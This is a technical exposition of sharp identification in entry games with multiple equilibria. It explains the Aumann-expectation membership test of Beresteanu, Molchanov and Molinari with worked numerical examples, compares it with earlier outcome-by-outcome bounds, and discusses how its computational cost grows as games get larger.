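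Continuity matters because a selection of this kind depends only on ε, with no randomness of its own. If every town with two equilibria had exactly ε = −0.1, the selection would have to treat them all alike, so both shops would open with probability 0.5 or 0.7 and nothing in between. One remedy is to let the selection also depend on a random number, which *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (2026) adds to the model for this purpose. When the shifters are continuous, the extra number does not change the set of averages. For example, both shops open with probability 0.6 if they toss a coin in each town with two equilibria, and also if they both open exactly when ε is above −0.1.

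Botosaru, Loh and Muris (2026), in *An Adversarial Approach for Models with a Linear-in-Measures Representation*, prove this equivalence for the two-firm entry game with mixed strategies. They add an explicit selector, a random variable that determines which equilibrium the firms play and that can depend on the shifters in any way, and show that the outcome distributions that some selector can produce are exactly those in the Aumann expectation. For any given ε, a selector that randomises produces a mixture of points in Q_θ. This mixture lies in the convex hull of Q_θ (the smallest convex set that contains Q_θ), which has the same Aumann expectation as Q_θ. Conversely, for every selection from Q_θ, some selector picks the matching equilibrium with certainty.

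### The membership test

Computing the whole Aumann expectation is prohibitively difficult in many games. When players can mix, the set may have curved sides and infinitely many corners, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it. But testing a candidate does not require the whole set, because a closed convex set is fully determined by its support function. For a set C and a direction u, the support function is

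h(C, u) = max { u′c : c in C },

where u′c is the inner product u₁c₁ + … + u_K c_K.

One can think of u as a scoring system that gives uₖ points when outcome k occurs. Then u′P(y|x) is the average score in the data, and h(Q_θ, u) is the highest expected score across the equilibria for a given draw of the shifters. In the entry example above, the direction u = (1, 0, 0, 0) gives one point when both firms stay out. The three equilibria have expected scores of 0, 0 and 3/8, so h(Q_θ, u) = 3/8.

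The main theorem of Beresteanu and colleagues is that θ belongs to the consistent set exactly when

max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of [ u′P(y|x) − E(h(Q_θ, u) | x) ] = 0 for almost every x.

In other words, a candidate passes if no scoring system gives the observed play a higher average score than the model could reach by always picking the highest-scoring equilibrium. This condition no longer involves the selection rule. For any θ and u, the remaining expectation is the average of a single number over ε, which the analyst can compute or simulate. The bracket is also concave in u, so any local maximum a search finds is the overall maximum.

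A second version of the test averages the positive values of the bracket over all directions instead of taking the largest one. A candidate is consistent exactly when this average is zero. The two versions always agree because the bracket is continuous in u, so if it is positive in one direction, it is also positive in nearby directions.

For the shops, it is enough to look at the probability that both open, because the probability that neither opens is one minus that. The direction u is then a single number between −1 and 1, the score for a town where both shops open. With θ = 0.2, the highest score is u where both must open, 0 where neither can, and the larger of u and 0 where there are two equilibria. The expected highest score is therefore

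0.5u + 0.2 max(u, 0),

which equals 0.7u when u is positive and 0.5u when it is negative. The table shows the value of the bracket for the two possible observations.

| Share of towns where both shops open | u = 1 | u = −1 | u = 0 | Maximum | Is θ = 0.2 consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | No |

To find the consistent set, the analyst repeats the test for other values of θ. For θ up to 0.5, the possible frequencies run from 0.5 to 0.5 + θ, and for larger θ they run from 0.5 to 1. An observed frequency of 0.65 is therefore compatible with every θ of at least 0.15. The data put no upper limit on θ, since even shops that would benefit greatly from each other might usually settle on the equilibrium in which neither opens.

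Observed shifters can narrow the set. Suppose some towns pay a subsidy of 0.1 to each shop that opens. In those towns, the possible frequencies start at 0.6 and, for θ up to 0.4, end at 0.6 + θ. If both shops open in 80% of subsidised towns, θ must be at least 0.2. A candidate must pass the test in both kinds of town, so the consistent set shrinks from θ ≥ 0.15 to θ ≥ 0.2. The selection rule can differ entirely between the two kinds of town, so the analyst can test each value of x separately.

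### Why the test works

The proof relies on an equality between two ways of calculating the highest average score:

E(h(Q_θ, u) | x) = h(𝔼(Q_θ | x), u).

On the left, the analyst finds the highest-scoring equilibrium for each draw of the shifters and then averages the scores. On the right, the analyst averages each selection over the draws and then finds the one whose average scores highest. No selection can exceed the left side, because its score at each draw is at most the highest score available there. One selection matches the left side by picking the highest-scoring equilibrium at every draw. If there are ties, a standard theorem guarantees that they can be broken in a way that gives a valid selection. The two sides are therefore equal. The same reasoning made it possible to find the steepest slope one household at a time.

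The other part of the proof is a fact about convex sets. A point p belongs to a closed convex set C exactly when u′p ≤ h(C, u) for every direction u. If p is in C, the inequality follows directly from the definition of the support function. If p is outside, let c be the point of C closest to p, and let u be the direction from c to p, scaled to length one. No point of C can have a higher score than c in this direction. If one did, moving slightly from c towards it would lead to a point that is in C, because C is convex, and that is closer to p than c is. So h(C, u) = u′c, and

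u′p − h(C, u) = u′(p − c) = ‖p − c‖ > 0.

The inequality therefore fails in at least one direction.

Let p be the observed distribution P(y|x), and let C be the Aumann expectation 𝔼(Q_θ | x). Then p is in C exactly when u′P(y|x) ≤ h(𝔼(Q_θ | x), u) for every u. By the first equality, the right side equals E(h(Q_θ, u) | x), which is much easier to calculate. The analyst only needs to check directions u of length one or less, because multiplying u by a positive number multiplies both sides by that number.

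### What the maximum measures

The maximum is never negative, because the unit ball includes u = 0, where the bracket is zero. A maximum of zero means the bracket is not positive in any direction.

When the maximum is positive, it equals the distance between the observed distribution p and c, the nearest distribution that the candidate can produce. The proof above found a direction in which the bracket equals this distance, and no other direction gives more. Since c is in C, h(C, u) is at least u′c, so the bracket is at most u′(p − c), which cannot exceed ‖p − c‖ when u has length one or less. In the shop example, 0.75 is 0.05 away from the nearest possible frequency, 0.7. If the analyst uses the probabilities of both outcomes, the observed distribution is (0.25, 0.75), the nearest possible one is (0.3, 0.7), and the distance is about 0.07. This choice changes the distance but not whether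 the candidate is rejected.

Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2008), in *Sharp identification regions in games*, describe the consistent set as the parameter values that minimise the distance between the observed distribution and the Aumann expectation. This is correct if the model is right, because the smallest distance is then zero. If the model is wrong, the values that minimise the distance may not be consistent. Suppose that both shops open in only 45% of towns. No positive θ can explain a frequency below 0.5, so every candidate misses by 0.05 and minimises the distance without being consistent. The analyst should therefore check that the minimum is zero and, as *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) notes, reject the model if it is not.

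Other measures of distance lead to the same consistent set. Instead of the scoring systems in the unit ball, Botosaru and colleagues use those that give each outcome between 0 and 1 points. The maximum over these systems equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the entry game, this distance is zero for exactly the same candidates as in the original test.

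### What the method assumes

To calculate Q_θ for every candidate, as the test requires, the analyst has to know how the players behave. In the application to games of complete information, Beresteanu and colleagues assume that the players choose simultaneously and play a Nash equilibrium. The method also works with other solution concepts, such as correlated equilibrium, if the analyst replaces Q_θ with the corresponding set. But if the concept is too restrictive, Q_θ will omit some distributions that actually occur, and the true payoffs may fail the test.

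The analyst must also know the form of the payoff functions, apart from a finite number of parameters. In the shop game, the analyst must know that each shop gains the same amount θ from the other's presence in every town. If the gain could depend on ε in an unknown way, each candidate would be a function. The test would still work for any one function, but the analyst would have to search another infinite-dimensional space, this time of payoffs. Beresteanu and colleagues also set one payoff per player to zero, which removes part of the ambiguity in inferring payoffs from play.

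The distribution of the unobserved shifters must likewise be known up to a finite number of parameters, which the analyst includes in θ. Without this assumption, the analyst could learn nothing from the shop data about the gain from being neighbours. If both shops open in 75% of towns, ε could be positive in 75% of towns and θ could be zero, but the same distribution of ε is also compatible with any larger θ. If the analyst knew only the shape of the distribution, the scale of the payoffs would still be undetermined, because doubling both θ and the range of ε changes none of the probabilities. Entry models therefore often fix the variance of the shifters at one, as Molinari does.

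A wrong assumption about this distribution can lead to the wrong conclusion about payoffs. Suppose that θ is 0.1 and ε is uniform between −0.6 and 0.4. Both shops might then open in 45% of towns. An analyst who assumes that ε runs from −0.5 to 0.5 would reject every candidate, even though the payoffs have the assumed form. An empty consistent set therefore does not show which assumption is wrong. A non-empty set does not show that the assumptions are right either. If both shops had opened in 65% of towns, an analyst with the wrong distribution would have found many candidates that pass.

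Finally, the theorem requires that the analyst place no restrictions on how the players select an equilibrium, because the predicted set may not be convex otherwise. Suppose the analyst knows that the shops follow a national custom, so that they choose the same equilibrium in every town with two equilibria, but doesn't know which one. For θ = 0.2, both shops then open in either 50% or 70% of towns, and 65% is impossible. But the set {0.5, 0.7} has the same support function as the interval from 0.5 to 0.7, so the test would still accept 65% and would produce an outer region. Beresteanu and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions can make the predicted set non-convex, and they leave these models aside.

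Not all restrictions have this effect. If the analyst knows that the two equilibria are equally likely at every ε, the only possible frequency is 0.6, and a single point is a convex set. The original test is still too lenient here, because it assumes that the shops could always choose the highest-scoring equilibrium. The approach of Botosaru and colleagues can handle this restriction, because it keeps the selector in the calculation and allows any condition linear in the joint distribution of the selector and the shifters. However, the analyst again has to work with the selector, although in a linear programme instead of an unstructured search.

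All of this assumes that the observed distribution P(y|x) is known, which in practice requires data from a very large number of markets. Beresteanu and colleagues deal with smaller samples separately.

### How the method developed

The mathematics is much older than its use in econometrics. In 1965, Robert Aumann, who later introduced correlated equilibrium, published a paper on integrating functions whose values are sets. He did this by integrating, one at a time, the ordinary functions that pick one point from each set. Zvi Artstein and Richard Vitale built on this in 1975 to define the expectation of a random set and prove the law of large numbers described above. A year later, Evgeny Dynkin and Igor Evstigneev published results on conditional expectations, which econometricians need for this method because they look at markets with particular values of x.

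The economists Arie Beresteanu and Francesca Molinari were the first to use the Aumann expectation to study partially identified models. In a 2006 working paper, which *Econometrica* published in 2008, they considered linear predictions of a variable that the analyst observes only as an interval. In that problem, the consistent set is a simple transformation of an Aumann expectation. The connection is less direct in games, where each candidate θ has its own Aumann expectation and the consistent set consists of the candidates whose expectation contains the data.

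Ilya Molchanov, a mathematician at the University of Bern, published a textbook on random sets in 2005. He visited Cornell University's economics department in October 2006, and the first draft of the joint paper dates from February 2007. The 2008 working paper covered only games of complete information. Around the same time, Alfred Galichon and Marc Henry were developing a different description of the consistent set for games with pure strategies, based on a theorem by Artstein about the probabilities of events. Their description does not extend to mixed strategies, which the Aumann expectation can handle.

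Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2009), in *Sharp identification regions in models with convex predictions*, extended the method to individual choice and incomplete data. This was possible because the proof allows each point of Q_θ to be any list of quantities whose averages the analyst can compare with the data, not only an outcome distribution. Suppose, for example, that the analyst wants the line that best predicts income from wealth but knows both only within brackets. A line is consistent if there are values within the brackets for which its prediction errors average zero and are uncorrelated with wealth. For each household, Q_θ contains the possible pairs of the error and the error multiplied by wealth. The test checks whether the Aumann expectation of Q_θ contains the point (0, 0).

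Beresteanu and colleagues revised the paper again in 2010 and published the final version in the November 2011 issue of *Econometrica*. The final version also covers games of incomplete information, in which players know things about their own payoffs that their rivals don't. More recently, *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* applies the same criterion to regressions where the analyst sees some explanatory variables only as intervals and others not at all. The points of its random sets are infinite sequences instead of finite lists, so it replaces the nearest-point argument with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which separates points from convex sets in infinite-dimensional spaces.

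## What does the membership test show in a two-firm entry game?

The entry game is small enough for an analyst to run the test by hand. As before, firm j earns 0 if it stays out, εⱼ if it enters alone, and εⱼ + θⱼ if its rival also enters. Suppose that ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and standard normal, and that the analyst observes so many markets that sampling error is negligible. Neither firm enters in 28.3% of the markets, firm 1 alone enters in 34.55%, firm 2 alone in 34.55%, and both in 2.6%. The analyst wants to know whether the payoffs θ₁ = θ₂ = −1 could have produced these figures.

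### What the candidate predicts

With these payoffs, a firm stays out if its ε is below 0, enters whatever its rival does if its ε is above 1, and otherwise enters only if its rival does not. A standard normal variable falls in these three ranges with probabilities 0.5, 0.1587 and 0.3413. Because ε₁ and ε₂ are independent, the probability of each kind of market is the product of the two firms' probabilities.

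| Equilibria | When they arise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only "neither enters" | Both ε values are below 0 | 0.2500 |
| Only "firm 1 alone" | ε₁ is above 1 and ε₂ below 1, or ε₁ is between 0 and 1 and ε₂ below 0 | 0.3042 |
| Only "firm 2 alone" | The same with the firms reversed | 0.3042 |
| Only "both enter" | Both ε values are above 1 | 0.0252 |
| Either firm alone, or both firms mix | Both ε values are between 0 and 1 | 0.1165 |

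The last row covers the middle region, where the outcome depends on the selection rule. In the mixed equilibrium, firm 1 enters with probability ε₂ and firm 2 with probability ε₁, since −θ₁ and −θ₂ both equal 1. The probability that neither firm enters is (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂), and the probability that both enter is ε₁ε₂.

Suppose the firms always play the mixed equilibrium in this region. To find how much this adds to the probability that neither enters, the analyst averages (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) over the region. The average splits into two identical factors:

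[ ∫₀¹ (1 − e) φ(e) de ]² = 0.1844² = 0.0340,

where φ is the standard normal density. In the same way, mixing adds

[ ∫₀¹ e φ(e) de ]² = 0.1570² = 0.0246

to the probability that both enter. The other 0.0579 goes to the two single-entrant outcomes, in equal parts.

These figures give the range of each outcome's probability across all selection rules. "Neither" and "both" are each least likely when the firms never mix and most likely when they always do. "Firm 1 alone" is most likely when firm 1 is the sole entrant throughout the middle region, and least likely when firm 2 is.

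| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither enters | 0.2500 | 0.2840 | 0.2830 |
| Firm 1 alone | 0.3042 | 0.4207 | 0.3455 |
| Firm 2 alone | 0.3042 | 0.4207 | 0.3455 |
| Both enter | 0.0252 | 0.0498 | 0.0260 |

Every observed frequency lies within its range, so an analyst who looked at the outcomes one at a time would accept the candidate.

### Why the combination is impossible

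The observed frequency of "neither" is almost as high as the candidate allows, and that of "both" is almost as low. A single selection rule has to produce these two frequencies together. The pure equilibria in the middle region always have exactly one entrant, so only mixing can raise "neither" above 0.25. To reach 0.283, the firms have to mix in most of the region. But when the firms mix, they sometimes both enter, which raises "both" as well.

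Scoring these two outcomes with opposite signs reveals the conflict. The direction u = (1, 0, 0, −1) gives a market one point if neither firm enters, minus one point if both do, and zero if only one does. The average score in the data is 0.283 − 0.026 = 0.257.

The theorem compares this with the highest average score that the candidate allows. Markets where "neither" is the only equilibrium contribute 0.2500, and markets where "both" is the only equilibrium contribute −0.0252. Those with a certain single entrant contribute nothing. In the middle region, either pure equilibrium scores 0, and the mixed equilibrium has an expected score of

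(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) − ε₁ε₂ = 1 − ε₁ − ε₂.

The highest-scoring equilibrium is therefore the mixed one when ε₁ + ε₂ is below 1 and a pure one otherwise. Averaging the larger of 0 and 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ over the region by numerical integration gives 0.0241. The total is

0.2500 − 0.0252 + 0.0241 = 0.2489.

The data's score is 0.0081 higher than any selection rule can achieve, so θ = (−1, −1) is not in the consistent set. In other words, if both firms enter in 2.6% of markets, the share of markets with no entrant can be at most 0.2489 + 0.026 = 27.5% under this candidate, but the share in the data is 28.3%.

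The scale of the scores changes the size of the gap but not the result of the test. The theorem uses directions of length at most one, and (1, 0, 0, −1) has length √2. Dividing it by √2 reduces the gap to 0.0057. With scores between 0 and 1, as Botosaru and colleagues use, the equivalent direction is (1, ½, ½, 0), and the gap is 0.0040.

Other directions might give a larger gap, but only slightly larger. The rule that picks the highest-scoring equilibrium in each market gives probabilities of 0.2795, 0.3449, 0.3449 and 0.0306 for the four outcomes. The distance between this distribution and the observed one is 0.0058. The maximum in the theorem equals the distance from the observed distribution to the nearest one that the candidate can produce, so it lies between 0.0057 and 0.0059.

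The example also shows why no fixed list of directions is enough when firms can mix. If the penalty for joint entry is w points instead of one, the mixed equilibrium has the highest score where (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) exceeds wε₁ε₂. This part of the middle region shrinks gradually as w rises, so each w gives a slightly different extreme distribution. These distributions form a curved edge of the Aumann expectation, and an observed distribution just outside that edge may fail the test only in directions with w close to one particular value.

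### A candidate that passes

The analyst can rule out a candidate by finding one direction with a positive gap, but can show that a candidate passes only by checking every direction or finding one selection rule that reproduces the data. Such a rule exists for θ = (−1.2, −1.2), so this candidate passes.

The middle region now runs from 0 to 1.2 for each firm and has probability 0.1482. Joint entry is the only equilibrium with probability 0.0132, about half as often as before, which leaves more room for joint entry by accident. Suppose that, when the game has three equilibria, the firms mix in 77% of the markets where ε₁ + ε₂ is below 1.2 and in 33% of the others. In the remaining markets of the region, each firm is equally likely to be the sole entrant. Then:

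- neither enters with probability 0.2500 + 0.0312 + 0.0018 = 0.2830;
- both enter with probability 0.0132 + 0.0055 + 0.0072 = 0.0260, allowing for rounding.

In each sum, the last two terms come from mixing below and above the 1.2 cutoff. By symmetry, each firm enters alone with half of the remaining probability, 0.3455. The candidate reproduces the data, so it belongs to the consistent set.

This selection rule is arbitrary. No theory of entry suggests that firms would mix in exactly 77% of one group of markets and 33% of another, and many other rules would fit equally well. The test requires only that some possible rule fits, however implausible it is.

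### Checking one outcome at a time

Before 2011, economists who left the selection rule open generally compared each outcome's probability with its own bounds, one outcome at a time. Andrews, Berry and Jia (2004), in *Confidence Regions for Parameters in Discrete Games with Multiple Equilibria*, used only the upper bound, which is the probability that every firm's action in the outcome is a best response to the other firms' actions.

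Ciliberto and Tamer add the lower bound and calculate both bounds from the same simulation. For each random draw of the unobserved shifters, a computer checks which outcomes are equilibria. It adds one to the upper count of every equilibrium, and one to the lower count only if there is a single equilibrium. They knew that this ignores some information, such as the requirement that the selection probabilities add up to one. They considered searching over the selection functions as well, which would have given the sharp set, but judged it too difficult in practice.

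Both papers assumed pure strategies, and Berry and Tamer explained how to extend the bounds to mixed ones. Beresteanu and colleagues show that the extended bounds are special cases of their test. In the direction u = (1, 0, 0, 0), the highest average score is the upper bound on the probability of "neither". The Andrews–Berry–Jia region comes from four such directions, one for each outcome. The Ciliberto–Tamer region also includes the lower bounds, which come from reversing the sign, as in (−1, 0, 0, 0), so it uses eight directions. The sharp test uses every direction, including those like (1, 0, 0, −1) that combine outcomes.

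Geometrically, the Ciliberto–Tamer bounds replace the Aumann expectation with the smallest box that contains it and has sides parallel to the axes. A candidate passes if the observed distribution is in the box. In the example, the observed distribution is near the corner of the box for θ = (−1, −1) where "neither" is high and "both" is low, but the Aumann expectation does not reach that corner.

The next table applies the three procedures to four candidates with θ₁ = θ₂, using the same data.

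| θ₁ = θ₂ | Upper bounds only (Andrews–Berry–Jia) | Upper and lower bounds (Ciliberto–Tamer) | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.985 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| −1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| −1.2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| −2.3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first candidate fails the lower bound on joint entry. Both ε values are above 0.985 in 2.63% of markets, so both firms would have to enter at least that often, but in the data both enter in only 2.6% of markets.

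The last candidate fails for almost the opposite reason to θ = (−1, −1). If competition lowers each firm's payoff by 2.3, joint entry is nearly always a mistake that results from mixing, and it can happen in at most 2.61% of markets. The observed 2.6% is just below this limit. To reach it, the firms would have to mix almost everywhere that joint entry is at all likely, and both would then stay out of more than 30% of markets. The data therefore lie in the box but outside the smaller set within it.

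Such bounds are not sharp, but they can be the better choice when the analyst does not trust the full model. Andrews and colleagues note that an analyst can use a single firm's best-response condition if data on its rivals are missing or the rivals' profits are hard to model. In their example, an airline's route network affects its profit from a given route but also results from the airline's choices. The full test would require a model of how all the networks form.

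The bounds can also save work, because a candidate that fails any of the eight simple checks would fail the full test too. An analyst can run the simple checks first and apply the full test only to the candidates that pass.

### How much smaller is the consistent set?

We can't tell from one set of invented frequencies how often the extra directions matter. Beresteanu and colleagues compared the regions in 360 versions of this game, again with independent standard normal shifters. They combined ten selection rules with 36 pairs of true payoffs, where θ₁ was between −1.8 and −0.8 and θ₂ was between −1.7 and −0.7. Each rule assigns fixed probabilities to the three equilibria throughout the middle region. Between 7% and 21% of markets had several equilibria, depending on the payoffs. For each version, they calculated the exact outcome distribution, which avoids sampling error, and then found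 all the payoffs between about −5 and 0 that each method accepts.

They ranked the 360 versions by how much the full test shortened the intervals for θ₁ and θ₂ compared with the Ciliberto–Tamer bounds. The table gives results for the versions at the top 15% mark, the median and the bottom 15% mark.

| | Top 15% | Median | Bottom 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True θ₁, θ₂ | −1.0, −1.3 | −0.8, −1.1 | −1.2, −1.5 |
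| Share of middle region: firm 1 alone, firm 2 alone, mixed | ¾, 0, ¼ | ¼, ½, ¼ | 0, ¼, ¾ |
| θ₁, Ciliberto–Tamer | −3.22 to −0.28 | −1.82 to −0.57 | −2.19 to −0.90 |
| θ₁, consistent set | −2.21 to −0.30 | −1.51 to −0.58 | −2.11 to −1.05 |
| θ₂, Ciliberto–Tamer | −3.22 to −1.15 | −1.82 to −0.64 | −2.19 to −0.79 |
| θ₂, consistent set | −2.32 to −1.16 | −1.55 to −0.64 | −2.13 to −0.90 |
| Reduction in area | 64% | 57% | 26% |

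The reduction in area ranged from 20% to 97% across the 360 versions, and it was below 25% in only 6% of them.

The improvement looks larger when measured by area than it would to an analyst interested in only one firm. In the median version, the area falls by more than half, but the interval for θ₁ shrinks by only 26% and the interval for θ₂ by only 23%. The full test rules out many pairs of θ₁ and θ₂ even though each value remains possible in other pairs.

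In the first version, almost all of the improvement is at the end of the interval where competition is most harmful. The Ciliberto–Tamer bounds allow a rival's entry to lower firm 1's payoff by up to 3.22 standard deviations of ε, while the full test limits the reduction to 2.21. The candidate θ = (−2.3, −2.3) in the earlier table suggests why. When competition is very harmful, the middle region is large, so the separate bounds are far apart, but joint entry is possible only as a by-product of mixing. At the other end of the interval, the two methods nearly agree, and upper bounds alone do slightly worse than both, with an interval from −3.22 to −0.22.

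In all ten selection rules, the firms mix in at least a quarter of the markets with several equilibria. The full test would improve on the separate bounds even more if the firms never mixed. Exactly 25% of markets would then have no entrant. Any mixing would raise this share, so the full test would accept only candidates that explain the data without mixing, and these form a curve with no area. The separate bounds would also accept a region around the curve, because they allow mixing to account for some of the joint entry without counting the markets that it leaves empty. The gain disappears if the analyst assumes pure strategies, because the Ciliberto–Tamer bounds are then already sharp for two firms.

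Beresteanu and colleagues then added a constant and two observed payoff shifters to each firm's profit in the three versions in the table, which raised the number of unknown parameters from two to eight. The shifters take four different pairs of values for firm 1 and five for firm 2. A candidate has to pass the test at every combination of these values, so the time needed for each candidate grows in proportion to the number of combinations.

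For the first version, the full test reduced the volume of the region by 64% for firm 1's four parameters and 63% for firm 2's. The reductions were 38% and 33% for the version that had been the median, and 52% and 46% for the one near the bottom. The last two switched order, so a version's ranking without observed variables does not reliably predict its ranking with them.

The effects of the observed variables are much easier to learn than the effect of competition. In the first version, the coefficient on firm 1's first variable has a true value of 0.5 and a consistent interval from 0.44 to 0.62. The interval for the competition effect θ₁, whose true value is −1, runs from −3.18 to −0.63. Even the outer regions give the correct sign for all four coefficients on the observed variables in all three versions, so the sharper test adds little for an analyst who only wants to know whether, say,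 a larger market raises profits.

### Finding the set by testing many candidates

The test checks one candidate at a time, so the analyst still has to find the candidates that pass. Molinari calls this search a non-trivial computational problem in its own right, since most sharp regions for structural models consist of all the points where some criterion reaches a given level.

The obvious method is to test every point on a grid. For the two-parameter game, a grid with steps of 0.01 between −5 and 0 has about 250,000 points, which is manageable. With eight parameters and only 20 values for each, the grid has more than 25 billion points. Most of the tests would be wasted on candidates far from the set.

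Beresteanu and colleagues used differential evolution, an algorithm that concentrates on promising areas. It starts with a population of randomly chosen candidates. In each generation, it forms a new candidate for every member by combining the parameter values of existing members, and replaces the member only if the new candidate passes the membership test. The computer records every candidate that passes. As the population moves into the consistent set, more of the new candidates combine points already inside it, so more of them pass.

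For a two-firm game with four parameters, a search with a population of 40 gave satisfactory results after 1,000 generations, or 40,000 membership tests. After 5,000 generations, or 200,000 tests, the points covered the set very well, while the intervals for the individual parameters barely changed. That stability is reassuring, but this kind of search can only find points inside the set, so the reported intervals may be slightly too short, and the search could miss a small piece of the set that is separate from the rest.

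Each test is a small optimisation problem that maximises a function over the direction u. The four outcome probabilities add up to one, so the analyst can leave one out and search over three dimensions instead of four, as Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011) prove in their *Supplemental Material*. Because the function is concave, standard software needed only about 10 to 25 steps per candidate.

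In most games, the analyst also has to simulate the model's side of the comparison. The computer draws many values of the shifters, finds every equilibrium for each draw, takes the highest score and averages these scores across draws. It uses the same draws throughout, so that differences between candidates don't come from the random numbers. But the average still contains some simulation error. In the hand calculation, the highest score has a standard deviation of about 0.475 across markets. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of the average would be 0.015, almost twice the gap of 0.0081 that ruled out θ = (−1, −1). With 100,000 draws, it would be 0.0015, small enough to detect the gap.

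Botosaru and colleagues avoid mistaken conclusions of this kind by replacing the continuous shifters with a finite set of values, solving a linear programme, and calculating how far the omitted values could change the answer. This gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the distance between the data and the model. The candidate is outside the consistent set if the lower bound is positive, and inside it if the upper bound is zero. Otherwise, the analyst adds more values and repeats the calculation. They give no general guarantee that this process will reach a conclusion, but any conclusion it reaches is reliable. For this entry game, they prove that finite linear programmes can approximate the distance as closely as the analyst likes.

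### What a pass or a failure establishes

Passing the test shows only that some selection rule makes the candidate fit the data. The test equally supports every candidate that passes, whether it lies in the middle of the consistent set or at its edge.

Failing the test is a stronger result than passing it, because it means no selection rule can make θ = (−1, −1) match the observed distribution of outcomes. If the model's other assumptions hold, the analyst can rule out this value without knowing how the firms choose between equilibria.

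If every candidate fails and the analyst knows the outcome probabilities exactly, as in the hand calculation, the analyst has to reject the model as a whole. An empty set is not conclusive in a finite sample, because Andrews and colleagues note that random variation alone can leave no candidate that satisfies the constraints. If every candidate passes, they call the model completely uninformative.

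As in the shop game, a wrong distribution of ε can leave the consistent set empty. Suppose the true payoffs are θ₁ = θ₂ = −1 and the firms play the mixed equilibrium whenever there are several equilibria, but ε has a mean of 0.1 instead of the assumed 0. Then 24.8% of markets have no entrant. Every candidate implies at least 25%, so all of them fail the test and the analyst learns that something is wrong. A slightly smaller error can be harder to notice.

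If the mean is 0.093, the analyst gets no such warning. Neither firm enters in 25.01% of markets, so some candidates pass. But these candidates must fit the data with almost no mixing, which confines them to a narrow strip where θ₁ and θ₂ are both between about −0.9 and −0.5, and the true value of −1 is outside it. An analyst would probably be pleased with such a precise result, but the precision comes entirely from a wrong assumption that the data narrowly fail to refute. *Information Based Inference* (2024) notes that when a model is wrong, the set may be spuriously tight or empty, and that readers may mistake a tight set for a sign of highly informative data.

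## Why does the exact test become intractable as games grow?

The two-firm entry game is easy to test because, ties aside, it never has more than three equilibria, and a short formula gives them all. In a larger game, a computer has to find the equilibria for every draw of the unobserved shifters and every combination of observed ones, then search over the directions u. The analyst repeats all of this for other candidate payoffs.

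These steps grow at different rates. If J players have m actions each, the game has m^J outcomes, and u has one entry per outcome. If no formula restricts the payoffs, there are J·m^J of them, one for each player and outcome. A simple method for finding the equilibria checks every combination of the players' supports, where the support of a strategy is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. Each player has 2^m − 1 possible supports, so there are (2^m − 1)^J combinations.

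| Game | Outcomes | Unrestricted payoffs | Combinations of supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 actions | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 players, 10 actions | 100 | 200 | 1,046,529 |
| 5 players, 2 actions | 32 | 160 | 243 |
| 10 players, 2 actions | 1,024 | 10,240 | 59,049 |

The search over u is the easiest step in games of these sizes. The function is concave, and maximising a concave function of 99 variables is routine. Even 1,023 variables are manageable, although a game with 20 players and two actions each would require more than a million.

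The search over candidates is much harder if every payoff is a separate unknown. With two players and ten actions each, setting the payoff of one action to zero for each player still leaves 180 unknowns, and a grid with only two values for each would have about 10⁵⁴ points. Econometricians therefore nearly always use a payoff formula with few parameters. In an entry game with ten firms, 90 numbers describe how much each firm's presence hurts each of the others, but ten are enough if all rivals hurt a given firm equally. The formula reduces the number of candidates, but the computer still has to solve the full game for each one.

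### How many equilibria can a game have?

Suppose that two friends who can't talk to each other each choose one of m cafés, and that both get 1 if they choose the same café and 0 otherwise. If both mix evenly over the same set of cafés, each café in the set gives the same chance of meeting, and any other café gives none. So every non-empty set of cafés yields an equilibrium.

In every equilibrium, both players choose with equal probability among the same set of cafés. This is because a player's expected payoff from a café is the probability that the friend goes there, so each player uses only the cafés that the friend is most likely to choose. Each non-empty set of cafés gives one equilibrium, so a game with m cafés has exactly 2^m − 1 equilibria, which is 3 for two cafés, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

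If meeting at some cafés is worth more than at others, the friends still have one equilibrium for every non-empty set of cafés, as long as every meeting has positive value. Each friend goes more often to the cafés the other values less, which keeps the other indifferent among the cafés in the set. So if the payoff shifters keep the value of each meeting place positive, every draw has 2^m − 1 equilibria.

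Storing all the equilibria soon becomes impractical, even for a single candidate. With ten actions and 100,000 draws, the two players' equilibrium strategies contain about two billion probabilities, which take up 16 gigabytes. With twenty actions, they take up about 34 terabytes.

Finding the equilibria can take a lot of computation even when there are few. In a two-player game without ties, both players use the same number of actions in equilibrium. With ten actions each, this reduces the number of support pairs from about a million to 184,755, but with twenty actions each there are still about 138 billion. For each pair, the computer solves a small system of linear equations and checks that no unused action would give a higher payoff.

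The correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set with flat sides. In two-player games, every extreme Nash equilibrium (one that is not a mixture of others) is a corner of this set. *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2010) describes a family of games in which the number of extreme Nash equilibria grows with the fourth power of the number of actions, while the number of corners grows factorially. In these games, finding the Nash equilibria by listing the corners would take longer than checking every combination of supports.

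### Covering the payoff shifters

The model's side of the test is an average over the unobserved shifters. If players use only pure strategies, the analyst can group the possible shifter values by their equilibria, then calculate the probability of each group. The entry game has five groups, one for each row of the earlier table of equilibria.

Larger games can have many more possible sets of equilibria. Without ties, two pure equilibria of a two-player game can't share a row or a column, because each player has only one best response to each action. A two-by-two game therefore has seven possible sets of pure equilibria, including the empty set, and a ten-by-ten game has 234,662,231. If every payoff has its own shifter with a wide enough range, all of these sets can occur. With mixed strategies, the analyst can group only games whose equilibria use the same supports, because the mixing probabilities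 usually change with the shifters. For example, in the middle region of the entry game, the mixed equilibrium is different for every ε.

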